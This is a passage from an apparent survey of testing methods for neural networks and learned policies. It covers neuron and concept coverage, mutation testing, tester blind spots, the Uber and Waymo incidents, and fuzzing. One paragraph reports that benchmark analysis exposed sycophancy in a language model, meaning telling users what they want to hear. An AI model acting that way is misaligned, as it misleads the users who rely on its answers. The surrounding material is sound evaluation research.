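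| | Neuron 1: max(0, x − y) | Neuron 2: max(0, y − x) | Neuron 3: max(0, x + y − 1) | Neuron 4: max(0, 1 − x − y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test A: x = 0.9, y = 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Test B: x = 0.2, y = 0.9 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Test C: x = 0.1, y = 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

With a threshold of 0, test A activates two of the four neurons, so its coverage is 50%. Test B adds neuron 2 and test C adds neuron 4, which brings the total to 100%. With a threshold of 0.5, neuron 3 no longer counts as covered, and the same three tests cover 75%.

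Suppose the network gives wrong answers whenever neuron 3's output is above 0.5, as it is when x and y are both 0.9. The suite misses this fault despite its 100% coverage at the lower threshold. The higher threshold would reveal the gap, but a tester can't know in advance which threshold to use.

Pei and colleagues wanted a replacement for code coverage. In most of the networks they tested, a single random input ran all the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons. They reasoned that a network's neurons serve the same purpose as a program's hand-written rules. In an image classifier, for example, some neurons may respond to colors and others to noses or wheels. If no test activates the neurons that respond to noses, the suite has not tested how the network uses noses. Measuring which neurons the tests activate reveals this gap even if no tester thought to check for noses.

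One of their examples is a classifier that mistakes a clown for a car because the picture activates both its "nose" neuron and its "red" neuron. Basic neuron coverage would not reveal that a test suite lacked the clown picture, because both neurons would already count as covered if the suite included an ordinary face and a red car.

Pei and colleagues also built a tool that alters inputs both to activate new neurons and to make similar networks disagree. Disagreement serves as the oracle, since it means at least one of the networks is probably wrong. In one case, a driving network correctly turned left on a road image but turned right, toward the guardrail, when the image was slightly darker. The tool found thousands of errors across 15 networks. But it searched for disagreements directly, so its success doesn't show that covering more neurons helped. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural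 Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) likewise attributes earlier results in general to the search for errors rather than to high coverage.

### Does it predict failures?

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) compared 2,095 suites of 100 images each. They altered the images slightly to make a network misread them. In many suites, the alterations were also designed to spread the network's activity more evenly across its neurons, which usually raises coverage. They then checked whether suites with higher coverage fooled the network more often.

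Harel-Canada and colleagues did this for 64 combinations of network, alteration method and threshold. The correlation was strong and positive in only 2 of them, and negative in 33. Images also tended to be less realistic when coverage was higher. They note that researchers have found a similar lack of correlation for code coverage in ordinary software.

Some of the negative correlations may come from the design of the experiment. An algorithm that pursues two goals usually does worse at each, and the share of images that fooled the network fell from 65% to 35% as the researchers gave more weight to spreading the activity. The results are therefore good evidence against generating tests to raise neuron coverage, which Harel-Canada and colleagues warn about, but weaker evidence about suites that people wrote for other reasons.

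Those networks classified images or steered cars. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) asked four questions about coverage in transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, with up to 7 billion parameters. They tried basic neuron coverage and newer measures such as boundary coverage, which counts neurons whose output leaves the range it had on the training data.

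The first question was whether coverage responds to errors. The experiment started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly, then added either altered copies that the model still classified correctly or altered copies that it got wrong. In the group of models that includes Llama-2, the harmless copies raised boundary coverage by 21.6 percentage points and the copies that caused errors raised it by 22.1. Across the measures, excluding one family that gave erratic results, errors added only about 0.3 points more than harmless changes, so nearly all the extra coverage came from the inputs being new.

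Coverage was higher for a varied suite than for suites made from altered copies of a few texts in 26 of 33 classification comparisons, and higher for suites with a better balance of categories in 30 of 33. It is therefore a reasonable sign of variety, though a tester with labeled examples can check the balance of categories by counting.

The last question was whether coverage helps to find failures. Ren and colleagues made random changes to texts, such as replacing words with synonyms, and kept building on the altered texts that increased coverage:

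| Guide for the search | Failures in 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|
| None (random changes) | 1,589 |
| Basic neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| Boundary coverage, upper limit only | 1,801 |
| All three measures | 2,045 |

Basic neuron coverage found 15 more failures than random changes, but two random searches of this size would typically differ by about 50. The three measures together found 29% more, which is a real gain for someone who can run the extra computation. However, these are counts of failing inputs, and many of those inputs may trigger the same mistake.

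Basic neuron coverage does badly when judged by whether it helps find more failures. The newer measures can help guide a search, but a high score on them is not a reason to think a suite is complete.

### Removing redundant tests

Coverage might still be useful for removing near-copies from a suite, such as the many that CheckList templates produce. Sekhon, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *White-box Testing of NLP models with Mask Neuron Coverage*, looked for sentences that cause almost the same activity inside a model.

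They measured the outputs of ordinary neurons and the attention values, which set how strongly each word in a text influences the model's representation of every other word. They divided each value's range into bins and counted the bins that a suite filled. BERT has about two million attention values for a text of the maximum length they used, so they first trained a filter to ignore words and pairs of words that hardly affect the model's predictions.

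The researchers started with 1,500 tests of each kind and discarded every test that filled no new bin. In their example, they keep "I liked the cabin crew" and discard "We like this food" and "I liked this aircraft" as redundant. Across 24 kinds of test, the suites shrank by 64% on average, and the researchers report that failure detection improved by 13% on average.

They measured detection by the failure rate, which can rise while the number of failures falls. Suppose that 300 of the 1,500 sentences fail, or 20%. A 64% cut leaves 540 sentences, and about 56% of them would have to fail for the suite to keep all 300 failures. If 33% failed, the rate would be higher than before, but the suite would have lost about 120 failures. That does no harm if the remaining sentences still reveal the same faults, but the failure rate does not show whether they do.

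Removing tests this way has a more basic problem. A model that ignores "didn't" may respond almost identically to "I liked the food" and "I didn't like the food". The filter could then discard the second sentence as redundant, even though it is the one the model gets wrong. It would be safer to remove near-copies only among sentences that test the same behavior and have the same correct answer.

### Coverage of a model's concepts

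Testers often have little idea what test to write for an uncovered neuron, because many neurons have no clear meaning. In *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026) instead use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to re-express a model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers call these features concepts, and software labels each one with a description, such as "English Premier League football discussions".

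For each benchmark question i, they average the activation of concept c over the words and word fragments in the text. If s(c, i) is this average, then

coverage of c = Σ s(c, i) / average of this sum over all concepts.

A value of 1 means the benchmark activates the concept as much as it activates the average concept. Bohacek and colleagues calculated this value for ten benchmarks covering factual knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, and ethics and bias, using the concepts of Llama 3.1 8B, and averaged the results.

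A few concepts had very high coverage and most had little. The highest included English football and the start of a new conversation. The lowest included referring to a user's earlier messages and keeping professional boundaries when a user asks for role-play. Another 314 concepts, about 1%, were missing, including some about law. Someone testing a chatbot would probably want to know about the role-play gap, and the method found it without anyone listing role-play in advance.

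The same activations can break down a model's benchmark score. If m(i) is the model's score on question i, from 0 to 1, then

score on c = Σ m(i) × s(c, i) / Σ s(c, i).

For example, if a concept has an activation of 0.9 on a question the model gets wrong and 0.1 on one it gets right, the model's score on that concept is 0.1 / 1.0, or 10%. Bohacek and colleagues used this method to find both known weaknesses, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and new ones. However, a low score may only mean that the concept tends to appear in hard questions.

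Testers still have to judge which gaps matter, since a mathematics benchmark doesn't need questions about football. When the researchers had a language model judge which Llama concepts were relevant to each benchmark, the relevant share ranged from 4.9% to 34.5%, so low coverage of a concept usually isn't a fault in the benchmark.

A relevant gap in coverage is an area nobody has tested, but the model may do well there. To find out whether concept coverage predicts failures, testers could write equal numbers of questions about neglected and well-covered concepts and compare the failure rates.

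The method also covers only concepts in the autoencoder's list, as Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge. If a driving network never learned to distinguish children from adults, that concept won't be on the list, and the method can't show that a suite fails to test it. Similarly, code coverage can't reveal that a programmer forgot a leap-year rule, because it only measures how much of the existing code the tests run.

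### Planting faults

None of these measures of activity depends on the oracle. If someone deleted every pass rule from a suite, its neuron coverage would stay the same, although the suite could no longer detect any faults. Mutation testing does depend on the oracle, because it measures whether the suite detects faults.

In mutation testing of ordinary software, a programmer makes a small change to a copy of the program, such as replacing "December" with "November" in a date function, and runs the tests again. The changed copy is called a mutant, and the suite kills it if a test that used to pass now fails. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the suite kills. If a mutant without the leap-year rule survives, the programmer knows to add a test for leap years.

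A learned policy has no such rules to edit, but testers can plant faults in its training. In *μPRL*, Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) based their planted faults on real mistakes. They examined 2,787 records from the programming sites Stack Exchange and GitHub, identified 48 types of fault, and designed 15 ways to plant them. Their tool includes eight of these, such as stopping training too early, choosing a poor discount factor, or letting the agent explore too little.

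Two agents can differ by chance even if neither has a planted fault. Thomas and colleagues therefore trained ten normal agents and ten faulty ones for each version of a fault, in pairs with the same random seeds. A suite kills a faulty agent if that agent fails significantly more of the tests than its normal partner. For example, if the normal agent fails 2 of 50 tests, the faulty one has to fail at least 10, because 9 failures would fall just short of the usual 5% significance threshold.

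The researchers excluded mutants that behaved too much like the normal agents even in the training situations, and those that failed almost everywhere. They then compared two kinds of suite. The weak suites contained the 50 situations, out of 200 random ones, in which the normal agent had been most firmly in control. The strong suites contained 100 situations in which a trained predictor expected the faulty agent to fail. These are the average mutation scores:

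| Task and training algorithm | Weak suite | Strong suite |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole, DQN | 66% | 71% |
| Balancing a pole, PPO | 45% | 55% |
| Landing a spacecraft, DQN | 31% | 77% |
| Landing a spacecraft, PPO | 8% | 73% |
| Parking a car, SAC | 20% | 95% |
| Parking a car, TQC | 3% | 53% |
| Controlling a humanoid robot, SAC | 0% | 17% |
| Controlling a humanoid robot, TQC | 5% | 10% |

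The strong suites scored higher on every task but missed most of the faults in the humanoid robot. With an earlier tool, from *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults* (2023), scores hardly differed between the two kinds of suite. Both killed 82% to 100% of its mutants on the pole and spacecraft tasks. A mutation score of 90% is therefore weak evidence that a suite is strong unless the mutants are hard to kill.

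The comparison favored the strong suites because they had twice as many tests, which makes smaller differences statistically significant, and because their situations came from predictors trained on the mutants' failures. The results show that the mutation score can be used to distinguish a very easy suite from one aimed at the mutants, but not that a suite with a higher score would find more faults in a policy that someone plans to release. A direct check would compare suites of equal size on policies with known faults that weren't used to design the mutants.

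Like an average score, the statistical test can also miss a serious fault that affects only one test. If a planted fault makes a car fail only the test with a child in the road, the car fails just one more test out of 50, and the mutant survives. Testers who care about that fault could plant it deliberately and require that particular test to fail, repeating the test and the training often enough to rule out chance.

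The mutation score comes closest of these measures to what testers want to know, because it counts detected faults. But how informative it is depends on which faults are planted. The faults in μPRL came from problems that developers had noticed and written about, so a suite could kill every mutant and still miss a kind of fault that nobody has reported.

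## What test designers fail to think of

Like planted faults, behavioral tests are limited to what somebody has thought of. A blind spot is a kind of failure that a suite cannot reveal because its designers did not think of the situation, the variation or the right response.

The most obvious gap in a test suite is a situation its designers did not imagine. When Ribeiro and colleagues wrote tests for sentiment systems, they did not think of hashtags that run words together, such as "#IHateYou", but Microsoft's own team later did.

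Designers can also think of a situation but never vary details that seem irrelevant. For example, someone inventing messages to an airline would have little reason to end one with a random web link. But when Ribeiro and colleagues added random links and usernames to real tweets, the output of Amazon's sentiment system changed for 24.8% of them.

A designer may also be mistaken about the correct response. Suppose someone designing a driving test believes a car may pass a stopped school bus as soon as the children have crossed. The test will then pass a car that moves off while the bus's red lights are still flashing. This is worse than having no test, because the wrong behavior raises the pass rate.

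Finally, a suite can include the right situation but make it too easy. Ribeiro and colleagues checked whether systems treated sentences such as "I am a black woman" as neutral, regardless of the group named. The three commercial systems always did, but BERT always gave a negative label for "black", "atheist", "gay" and "lesbian", and a positive one for "Asian" and "straight". The test exposed BERT's bias, but a system can pass it and still be biased in longer or less direct sentences.

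### How people choose what to test

Ribeiro and colleagues ran an experiment to see what testers think of with and without help. They recruited 18 people with experience in language processing, 8 from industry and 10 from universities. The participants had two hours to test a version of BERT that decides whether two questions mean the same thing. Six got no guidance, six got short descriptions of the CheckList capabilities, and six got both the descriptions and the software for writing templates. These are the averages per person:

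| | No guidance | Capabilities | Capabilities and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Examples per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Serious bugs found | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

A bug counts as serious if the participant rated it at least 3 out of 5, meaning that it was worth investigating and fixing. Another person, who had written none of the tests, gave nearly identical ratings overall.

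The unaided group tested only typing errors, vocabulary, synonyms and, in a few cases, who did what to whom. Testers given just a short list of topics found more than twice as many serious bugs. The unaided group had as much time as the others and fewer instructions to read, so lack of time doesn't explain the gap.

Templates raised that number only from 5.5 to 6.2, which could easily be due to chance with six people per group. But Ribeiro and colleagues noticed that people without templates often chose the right topic and still missed bugs because their examples were too similar. For instance, five sentences that all use "not" test negation only in an easy form.

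Together, the guided participants came up with equivalents of almost all the simple tests the researchers had written for this task, plus some new ones. This shows the list is a good prompt, but it may also mean that everyone who uses it tests much the same things.

Experienced teams miss tests too. Ribeiro and colleagues spent about five hours with the team behind Microsoft's sentiment system, which already had many customers and its own benchmarks for topics such as negation and emojis. Without seeing the researchers' tests, the team thought of about 30 and had time to run about 20. Many overlapped with the researchers' tests, but others were new to the researchers, including tests of implied negation ("I wish it was good") and of complaints that depend on what a customer expects, such as a message that there was no air conditioning.

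The team found many bugs it had not known about and tested negation much more thoroughly than before. In the researchers' own tests, the team's system had failed every sentence of the type "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", so the team's negation benchmark may have contained mostly easier forms. The session had no comparison group, so nobody can tell how much of its success came from CheckList rather than from five hours of concentrated attention.

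Writing more tests does not necessarily add variety. In the study of the Tug-of-War agent, seven graduate students took a half-hour tutorial and then wrote rules for the agent's predictions. Lam and colleagues sorted the useful rules into 15 kinds. The most prolific student wrote 41 useful rules but concentrated on checking the limits of a narrow set of features. Another wrote 13, which covered 10 of the 15 kinds.

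The prolific student often varied a rule they had just written. After writing one about which player wins when a particular base falls, they wrote seven more with almost the same structure, changing the lane or the player. The game's three troop types beat one another as in rock, paper, scissors, but only one of the 110 useful rules from all seven students was about this.

Another 16 rules, about one in eight of the total, were unsound because the students had made wrong assumptions about the game, so an agent could break one by predicting correctly. People who know a game well would probably make fewer such mistakes. The researchers could identify these mistakes because they had developed the game environment themselves, but the designers of a driving test or a hate speech test have no such authority to consult.

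### Suggesting topics with a language model

In *Beyond Testers' Biases*, Yang, Rustogi and colleagues (2023) present Weaver, a tool meant to help testers consider a wider range of concepts. The tester enters a topic, such as "climate change", and a language model lists related concepts, including its types, motives and locations. Weaver then recommends a relevant but varied selection of them.

Twenty graduate students tested how well the ChatGPT of the time could identify a text's position on feminism or climate change. Each student tested one topic with Weaver and the other without it, spending 25 minutes on testing and 5 on choosing concepts for future tests. In both conditions, a language model also suggested test sentences.

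With Weaver, the students identified 57.6% more concepts, and those concepts fell into 47.7% more clusters of similar ideas. Without it, they increasingly returned to areas they had already covered. But the students found about 11 failures on average with or without Weaver.

One explanation is that a tester who finds a weak area can keep finding failures in it for 25 minutes. Yang and colleagues expect the wider range of concepts to lead to more bugs in longer sessions, though they did not test this. Eleven failures in one area may also come from fewer underlying faults than eleven spread over several areas, but a count of failures doesn't show this.

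In a separate case study, a developer used Weaver to test a program that turns transcripts into instructions. The developer found that the program always kept the steps in transcript order, even when they needed reordering. The developer had worked on the program for a while without considering this.

Weaver also has biases. Students who used it to test the feminism topic explored violence much more often but rarely considered science and engineering, possibly because they relied too much on its suggestions.

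Yang and colleagues checked how complete the lists were by comparing them with concepts that people had identified for four tasks. The lists contained about 91% of these concepts but missed some combinations, such as the use of fossil fuels in developing countries. For two of the tasks, the concepts came from the same students, working without Weaver. The 91% therefore shows that the lists include most of what people think of, but it doesn't measure how much both the people and the lists leave out.

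### Why separate designers miss the same things

A company can try to avoid blind spots by having one person build the system and another write the tests. If the developer overlooks a fraction d of situations, and the tester overlooks a fraction t of the ones the developer missed, then

share that both overlook = d × t.

Suppose the developer and the tester each miss 10% of situations. If their oversights are unrelated, the tester misses 10% of what the developer missed, so both miss the same 1% of situations. But if the tester misses half of what the developer missed, both miss the same 5%.

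Knight and Leveson studied a similar question about programs in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Engineers sometimes run several separately written versions of a program and accept the majority answer. This makes a system much more reliable if the versions fail independently, but it can't correct a mistake that most of them share.

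Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. After a program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more. They compared its results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

The programs were reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed less than 1% of the tests. If programs with these failure rates had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same test in about 126 of the million tests. This happened in 1,255 tests, including two in which eight programs failed.

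Students at different universities made related mistakes. One program failed 323 tests, and a program from the other university failed the same 323. The second program failed only 936 tests in total, so chance alone would usually have produced no overlap.

About half the faults involved more than one program. For example, the programs had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student remembered only one of these cases. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because the programs rounded their numbers.

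Knight and Leveson suggest several explanations. Some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, and the students gave similar answers when asked which parts were hardest. Compilers and ordinary tests may also catch individual slips but miss mistakes that come from common misconceptions.

Someone who forgets that the angle can be 0 may leave that case out of a test suite as easily as out of a program. But the experiment studied programs, not tests. It used one problem, and the longest program had only 1,004 lines. Knight and Leveson caution that the result may not extend to other programs. Some supporters of the method criticized the experiment. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the critics' statements were inaccurate.

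For a learned policy, the overlap may be even greater if the same people choose both the training situations and the tests. A team that never thinks of a dirty camera lens will leave it out of both.

Shared oversights also make agreement between testers misleading. Suppose two teams independently list situations to test. If the first lists a situations, the second lists b, and m appear on both lists, a standard estimate of the total number of situations is

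a × b / m.

This works if the second team's list is like a random sample of all the situations. The first team should then have found the same share of that list, m / b, as it found of all the situations.

Now suppose there are 100 obvious situations and 100 obscure ones, and each team has an 80% chance of thinking of any given obvious situation but only a 10% chance for an obscure one. On average, each team lists 90 situations, and 65 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 90 × 90 / 65, or about 125. The two lists together contain 115 different situations, so the teams would conclude that they had missed about 10. They have actually missed 85, of which 81 are obscure.

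According to *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a post on the software engineering blog Shape of Code, language models have made it much cheaper to write several versions of a program, and people have started experimenting with this again. Versions written by the same model may share its mistakes. A program and its tests may also share mistakes if one model writes both.

### The Tempe crash

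Accident reports and recall filings describe what a vehicle did wrong, but they seldom list the tests it had passed. They can show what kind of gap in the company's test suite would explain a failure, but usually not whether the suite had that gap, since it may have included the scenario and the vehicle may have passed.

On 18 March 2018, an automated test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. She was crossing outside a crosswalk, according to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

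According to the investigators' account, quoted in Streetsblog (2019), the system sensed Herzberg nearly six seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because she was not at a crosswalk. It kept switching between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown object", and could not predict her path correctly. The investigators wrote that the "system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". With 1.2 seconds left, the system identified a bicycle moving into the car's path, but by then it was too late to brake safely (WLRN, 2019). Police determined that the car's human operator had been watching a television show.

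This is unusually direct evidence that a system's design left out a situation. Someone at Uber had probably imagined a person crossing away from a crosswalk. The designers may have left the case for later, or assumed that a pedestrian's location would not affect whether the system recognized one. An invariance test could have exposed the fault by moving the same pedestrian from a crosswalk to an ordinary stretch of road and requiring the system to recognize them in both places. The investigators' statement is about the design, so it doesn't show whether Uber ran such a test.

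Uber also had not designed the car to brake hard to make an unavoidable crash less severe, according to Fox Business' *New NTSB report in fatal crash involving self-driving car* (2019). This is consistent with Uber being wrong about how the car should respond, although it may have had other reasons. A test that checked only for a collision would have missed the problem, because the car would fail an unavoidable crash whether or not it braked hard.

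### Waymo's recalls

In June 2026, Waymo issued a recall over incidents in freeway construction zones, which it describes in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. In six incidents in Phoenix in April, its cars failed to recognize ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it changed how its operations handled closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

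Waymo says the cars in the Bay Area incidents may have failed to recognize the zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both.

If a car fails to recognize a construction zone, its designers may have overlooked a variation in signs or cones, or tested only closures that were too easy. The priority problem could mean that the designers were wrong about the right response, but training could also have produced the wrong balance without anyone choosing it. A test with a construction zone on an otherwise empty freeway would not reveal this problem, because the car would have no other hazard to avoid. The filing does not describe Waymo's test suite, so these are only possible explanations.

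By 29 June, Waymo had updated the software on all the affected cars, but closed lanes were still a problem in the fall. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. In November, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars and kept them off freeways while it worked on a remedy.

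Waymo had already recalled cars over closed freeway lanes, so a failure to think of such lanes cannot explain these later incidents. Tests of the June update may have been easier than the situations the cars later encountered. The update may also have passed difficult tests and still failed occasionally, since even a low failure rate can produce 11 incidents in a large fleet. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the November recall's closed-lane incidents, so they would not have affected its fleet's injury crash rate.

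The day after the last three incidents, a Waymo car tried to overtake police who were holding back traffic on a freeway. In this maneuver, called a traffic break, patrol cars with their lights on weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. Hogan, who explains it in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, had never heard of it before moving to California. A traffic break is a plausible example of a situation nobody imagined, but neither journalist had evidence about whether Waymo had tested it.

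The second November recall concerned intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), it followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked the officer from view. This seems most like a variation that the test designers overlooked. A test in which the officer stays in full view would check whether the car responds correctly to hand signals, but not whether it keeps following them after losing sight of the officer.

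Two earlier filings show more clearly how a car can recognize a situation and still respond wrongly. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo reported that on faster roads its cars might detect a flooded lane and slow down but not stop. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), it reported that cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus could move off before the bus turned off its flashing lights or pulled in its stop sign. A test that ended as soon as the car stopped would have missed the school bus fault.

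Waymo updated its software to fix the school bus problem, but in November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations under investigation happened after Waymo said it had released the fix.

### Can a suite reveal more than its authors imagined?

These cases might suggest that a test suite cannot reveal a failure that nobody imagined, because every test covers a situation someone specified, and people can specify only what they imagine.

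Test designers can imagine a situation without predicting what a policy will do in it, so their tests can reveal failures they didn't expect. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote simple sentences such as "I like this seat" as basic checks and were surprised when Google's system failed 15% of them. They wrote a question about a doctor and a secretary to test negation, but the results suggested stereotypes about jobs.

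Tests can also include situations their authors did not imagine. Templates produce sentences that nobody wrote individually, and CheckList's software can suggest words for the slots. For "I really … the flight", its suggestions include "enjoyed" and "loved" but also "regret", which someone thinking of positive verbs might not have considered. But a template changes only the parts its author chose to vary, so this one will never produce a hashtag, however many words the software suggests.

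Watching a policy can suggest new tests. In the Tug-of-War study, students based 30 of their 110 useful rules on flaws they had seen in examples of the agent's predictions. About two-thirds were original, including some forms the researchers had not considered. One student's rule was that an agent should have no chance of winning in a lane where its base has been destroyed. The agent broke even this rule, which surprised the researchers. But observers can find only the mistakes that occur while they are watching and that they recognize as mistakes.

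Incident reports can reveal cases that test designers did not imagine. The collision at the hand-directed intersection gave Waymo's engineers a specific variation to test, whether or not they had thought of it before. But reports come only after a failure, and they are incomplete because people may not notice or report a mistake that causes no harm.

None of these methods reliably corrects a mistaken belief about how the policy should respond. A test author who thinks that "not uncommon" means "rare" can use a template to repeat the mistake in hundreds of tests. Someone who shares that belief will see nothing wrong when watching the policy. An incident can expose the mistake if the harm is obvious, as when a car drives into deep water, but users may never complain about a chatbot's misleading answer.

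The argument does hold in a weaker form, since passing a suite is not evidence about situations very different from those in it. Developers can get some idea of how many such situations there are by checking how many new incidents match a scenario already in the suite, as Waymo did with simulated collisions from its test drives. To see whether designers are missing fewer situations over time, a company would have to repeat this check on each new set of incidents before adding them to the suite.

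## Automatic test generation and failure search

Testers can also have a program generate thousands of situations, run a policy in each, and keep the ones in which it fails. This can reveal failures that no designer imagined, but only in situations the program can create.

### Finding the dangerous moments in a game

*Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler, Cano Córdoba and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to test agents that play the video game Super Mario Bros. Before any agent is tested, a search program finishes the level by trying one action after another. Whenever Mario dies, the program goes back to an earlier point and tries something else, until it reaches the goal. The points on the successful route where it had to turn back are boundary states, in which a wrong move makes death unavoidable.

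To test an agent, the researchers replay the program's actions up to a boundary state, hand control to the agent and check whether Mario dies within a set number of steps. They start other tests slightly earlier or later. Nobody has to list the pits and enemies, and the tests are solvable because the program reached the goal from each starting state. But these states all lie along one route, so Tappler and colleagues also alter and recombine the program's action sequences to reach a wider range of states.

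### Fuzzing a policy

Fuzzing means running a program on random inputs and then on altered versions of the most promising ones. Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021), in *MDPFuzz*, applied it to policies. Their method works as follows:

1. Choose random starting states and run the policy from each.
2. Pick one of them, favoring those where a tiny change had a large effect on the total reward.
3. Change it slightly and run the policy again.
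4. If the policy crashes, record the new starting state as a failure.
5. Otherwise, keep the new state for further changes if it earned less reward than the old one, or if the run went through an unusual sequence of states.
6. Go back to step 2 until the time runs out.

Suppose a car earns a reward of 90 when it starts 20 meters behind a truck and 80 when it starts 18 meters behind. The lower reward suggests the second start is closer to a crash, so the program keeps that start and changes it again. After a few more changes, the program may find a gap at which the car hits the truck.

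In 12-hour tests on five models, including models for driving and for avoiding aircraft collisions, the method found 598 runs that ended in a crash.

In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) found serious errors in the original code. In one game, for example, the code stored the final states of runs instead of their starting states. They reimplemented the method and compared it with random testing and with a version that ignores novelty in step 5. They ran 5,000 tests with each method on each of seven tasks.

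Both fuzzers found more failures than random testing on six tasks, and all three methods tied on the seventh. But the version without the novelty rule found at least as many failures as the full method on every task, including 175% more on aircraft collision avoidance and 33% more in simulated driving. Calculating novelty also more than doubled the running time on every task except driving.

As with neuron coverage, searching for new activity did not find more failures. But a failure count is a harsh test of a rule meant to add variety, since a hundred crashes into the same truck may all come from one fault. On two tasks, random testing seemed to find a wider spread of failures than either fuzzer, as both fuzzers concentrated on a few clusters.

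### When the reward gives no direction

Step 5 depends on reward falling as the policy gets closer to failure. In Cart Pole, where an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, every successful run earns 500 points, so a run in which the pole nearly fell earns the same reward as an easy one.

Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, instead ask a person which starting states should be hardest. In Cart Pole, these are the states that are far from balance and moving fast. Their program spreads tests evenly over the range of starting states but tries the hard region first.

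It does this one quantity at a time, roughly by choosing the value farthest from those already tried. Suppose earlier tests used 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. The next test uses 1, which is 0.3 from the nearest earlier value, while the middle of the widest gap, 0.5, is only 0.2 from its nearest. This rule favors the ends of the scale. If the person expects the hardest cases in the middle, they can use a simple formula to move the early tests there.

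Lin and colleagues tested agents that failed only 56 to 226 of 100,000 random tests. They compared their method with random testing, MDPFuzz, a second fuzzer called CureFuzz, and quality-diversity search, which looks for failures with different kinds of behavior. These are the average numbers of tests needed to find the first failure, over 20 repetitions:

| Method | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Humanoid |
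|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure-based testing | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| CureFuzz | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |
| Quality-diversity search | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |

The three methods that use reward did much worse than random testing on Cart Pole. On Mountain Car, where a car has to build up speed to climb a hill, starting states with low rewards surround the failures, and MDPFuzz needed the fewest tests, at 96. The human hint was also slightly wrong there, because the failures were not quite in the middle. But the count of 96 leaves out 2,000 passing runs that the researchers used to prepare MDPFuzz. If those runs are included, failure-based testing needed fewer runs on Mountain Car too.

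The Humanoid result is probably too favorable to failure-based testing. That agent failed 112 of 100,000 random tests, so random testing should need about 893 tests on average to find a failure, and the 1,261 was partly bad luck. Compared with 893, failure-based testing saves about 41% of the tests instead of 58%.

The first failure matters most to someone who wants to know whether a nearly flawless policy can fail at all. To locate the rest, Lin and colleagues mapped the failures of nine agents on the three simpler tasks. Many failures formed blocks in the regions people had expected, regardless of the algorithm used to train the agent. Others were isolated points elsewhere, and the hint did not help find them.

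### Predicting failures before running them

A single run in a detailed simulator can take tens of seconds. In *DREAMTEST*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of simulator runs by using a world model, a network that learns to predict how an environment changes. They train it on the agent's training log to predict what the agent will observe and do next, when the episode will end, and whether it will end in failure.

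For each possible starting set-up, the world model generates several predicted episodes. The failure score of one predicted episode is

Σ P(the episode ends at step t) × P(failure at step t),

where the sum runs over the steps. Averaging the scores of the predicted episodes gives the score of the set-up. A search program looks for set-ups with high scores and proposes 50 to run in the real simulator, which decides whether each is a failure. A wrong prediction can therefore waste a run but cannot add a false failure.

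Xu and colleagues compared this with simpler predictors that go straight from the set-up to a score. These are the average numbers of new failures in 50 simulator runs, with the best search program for each kind of predictor:

| Method | Parking a car | Humanoid robot | Driving on a track |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamTest | 14.5 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| Best simpler predictor | 11.2 | 17.6 | 6.8 |
| Random testing or MDPFuzz | under 1 | at most 4 | under 1 |

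The difference between DreamTest and the best simpler predictor on the humanoid could be due to chance (p = 0.10). Random testing found surprisingly few failures on the driving task, probably because the random roads were easier. The finished agent failed on 12.8% of the roads re-run from the training log, so 50 similar roads would produce about six failures.

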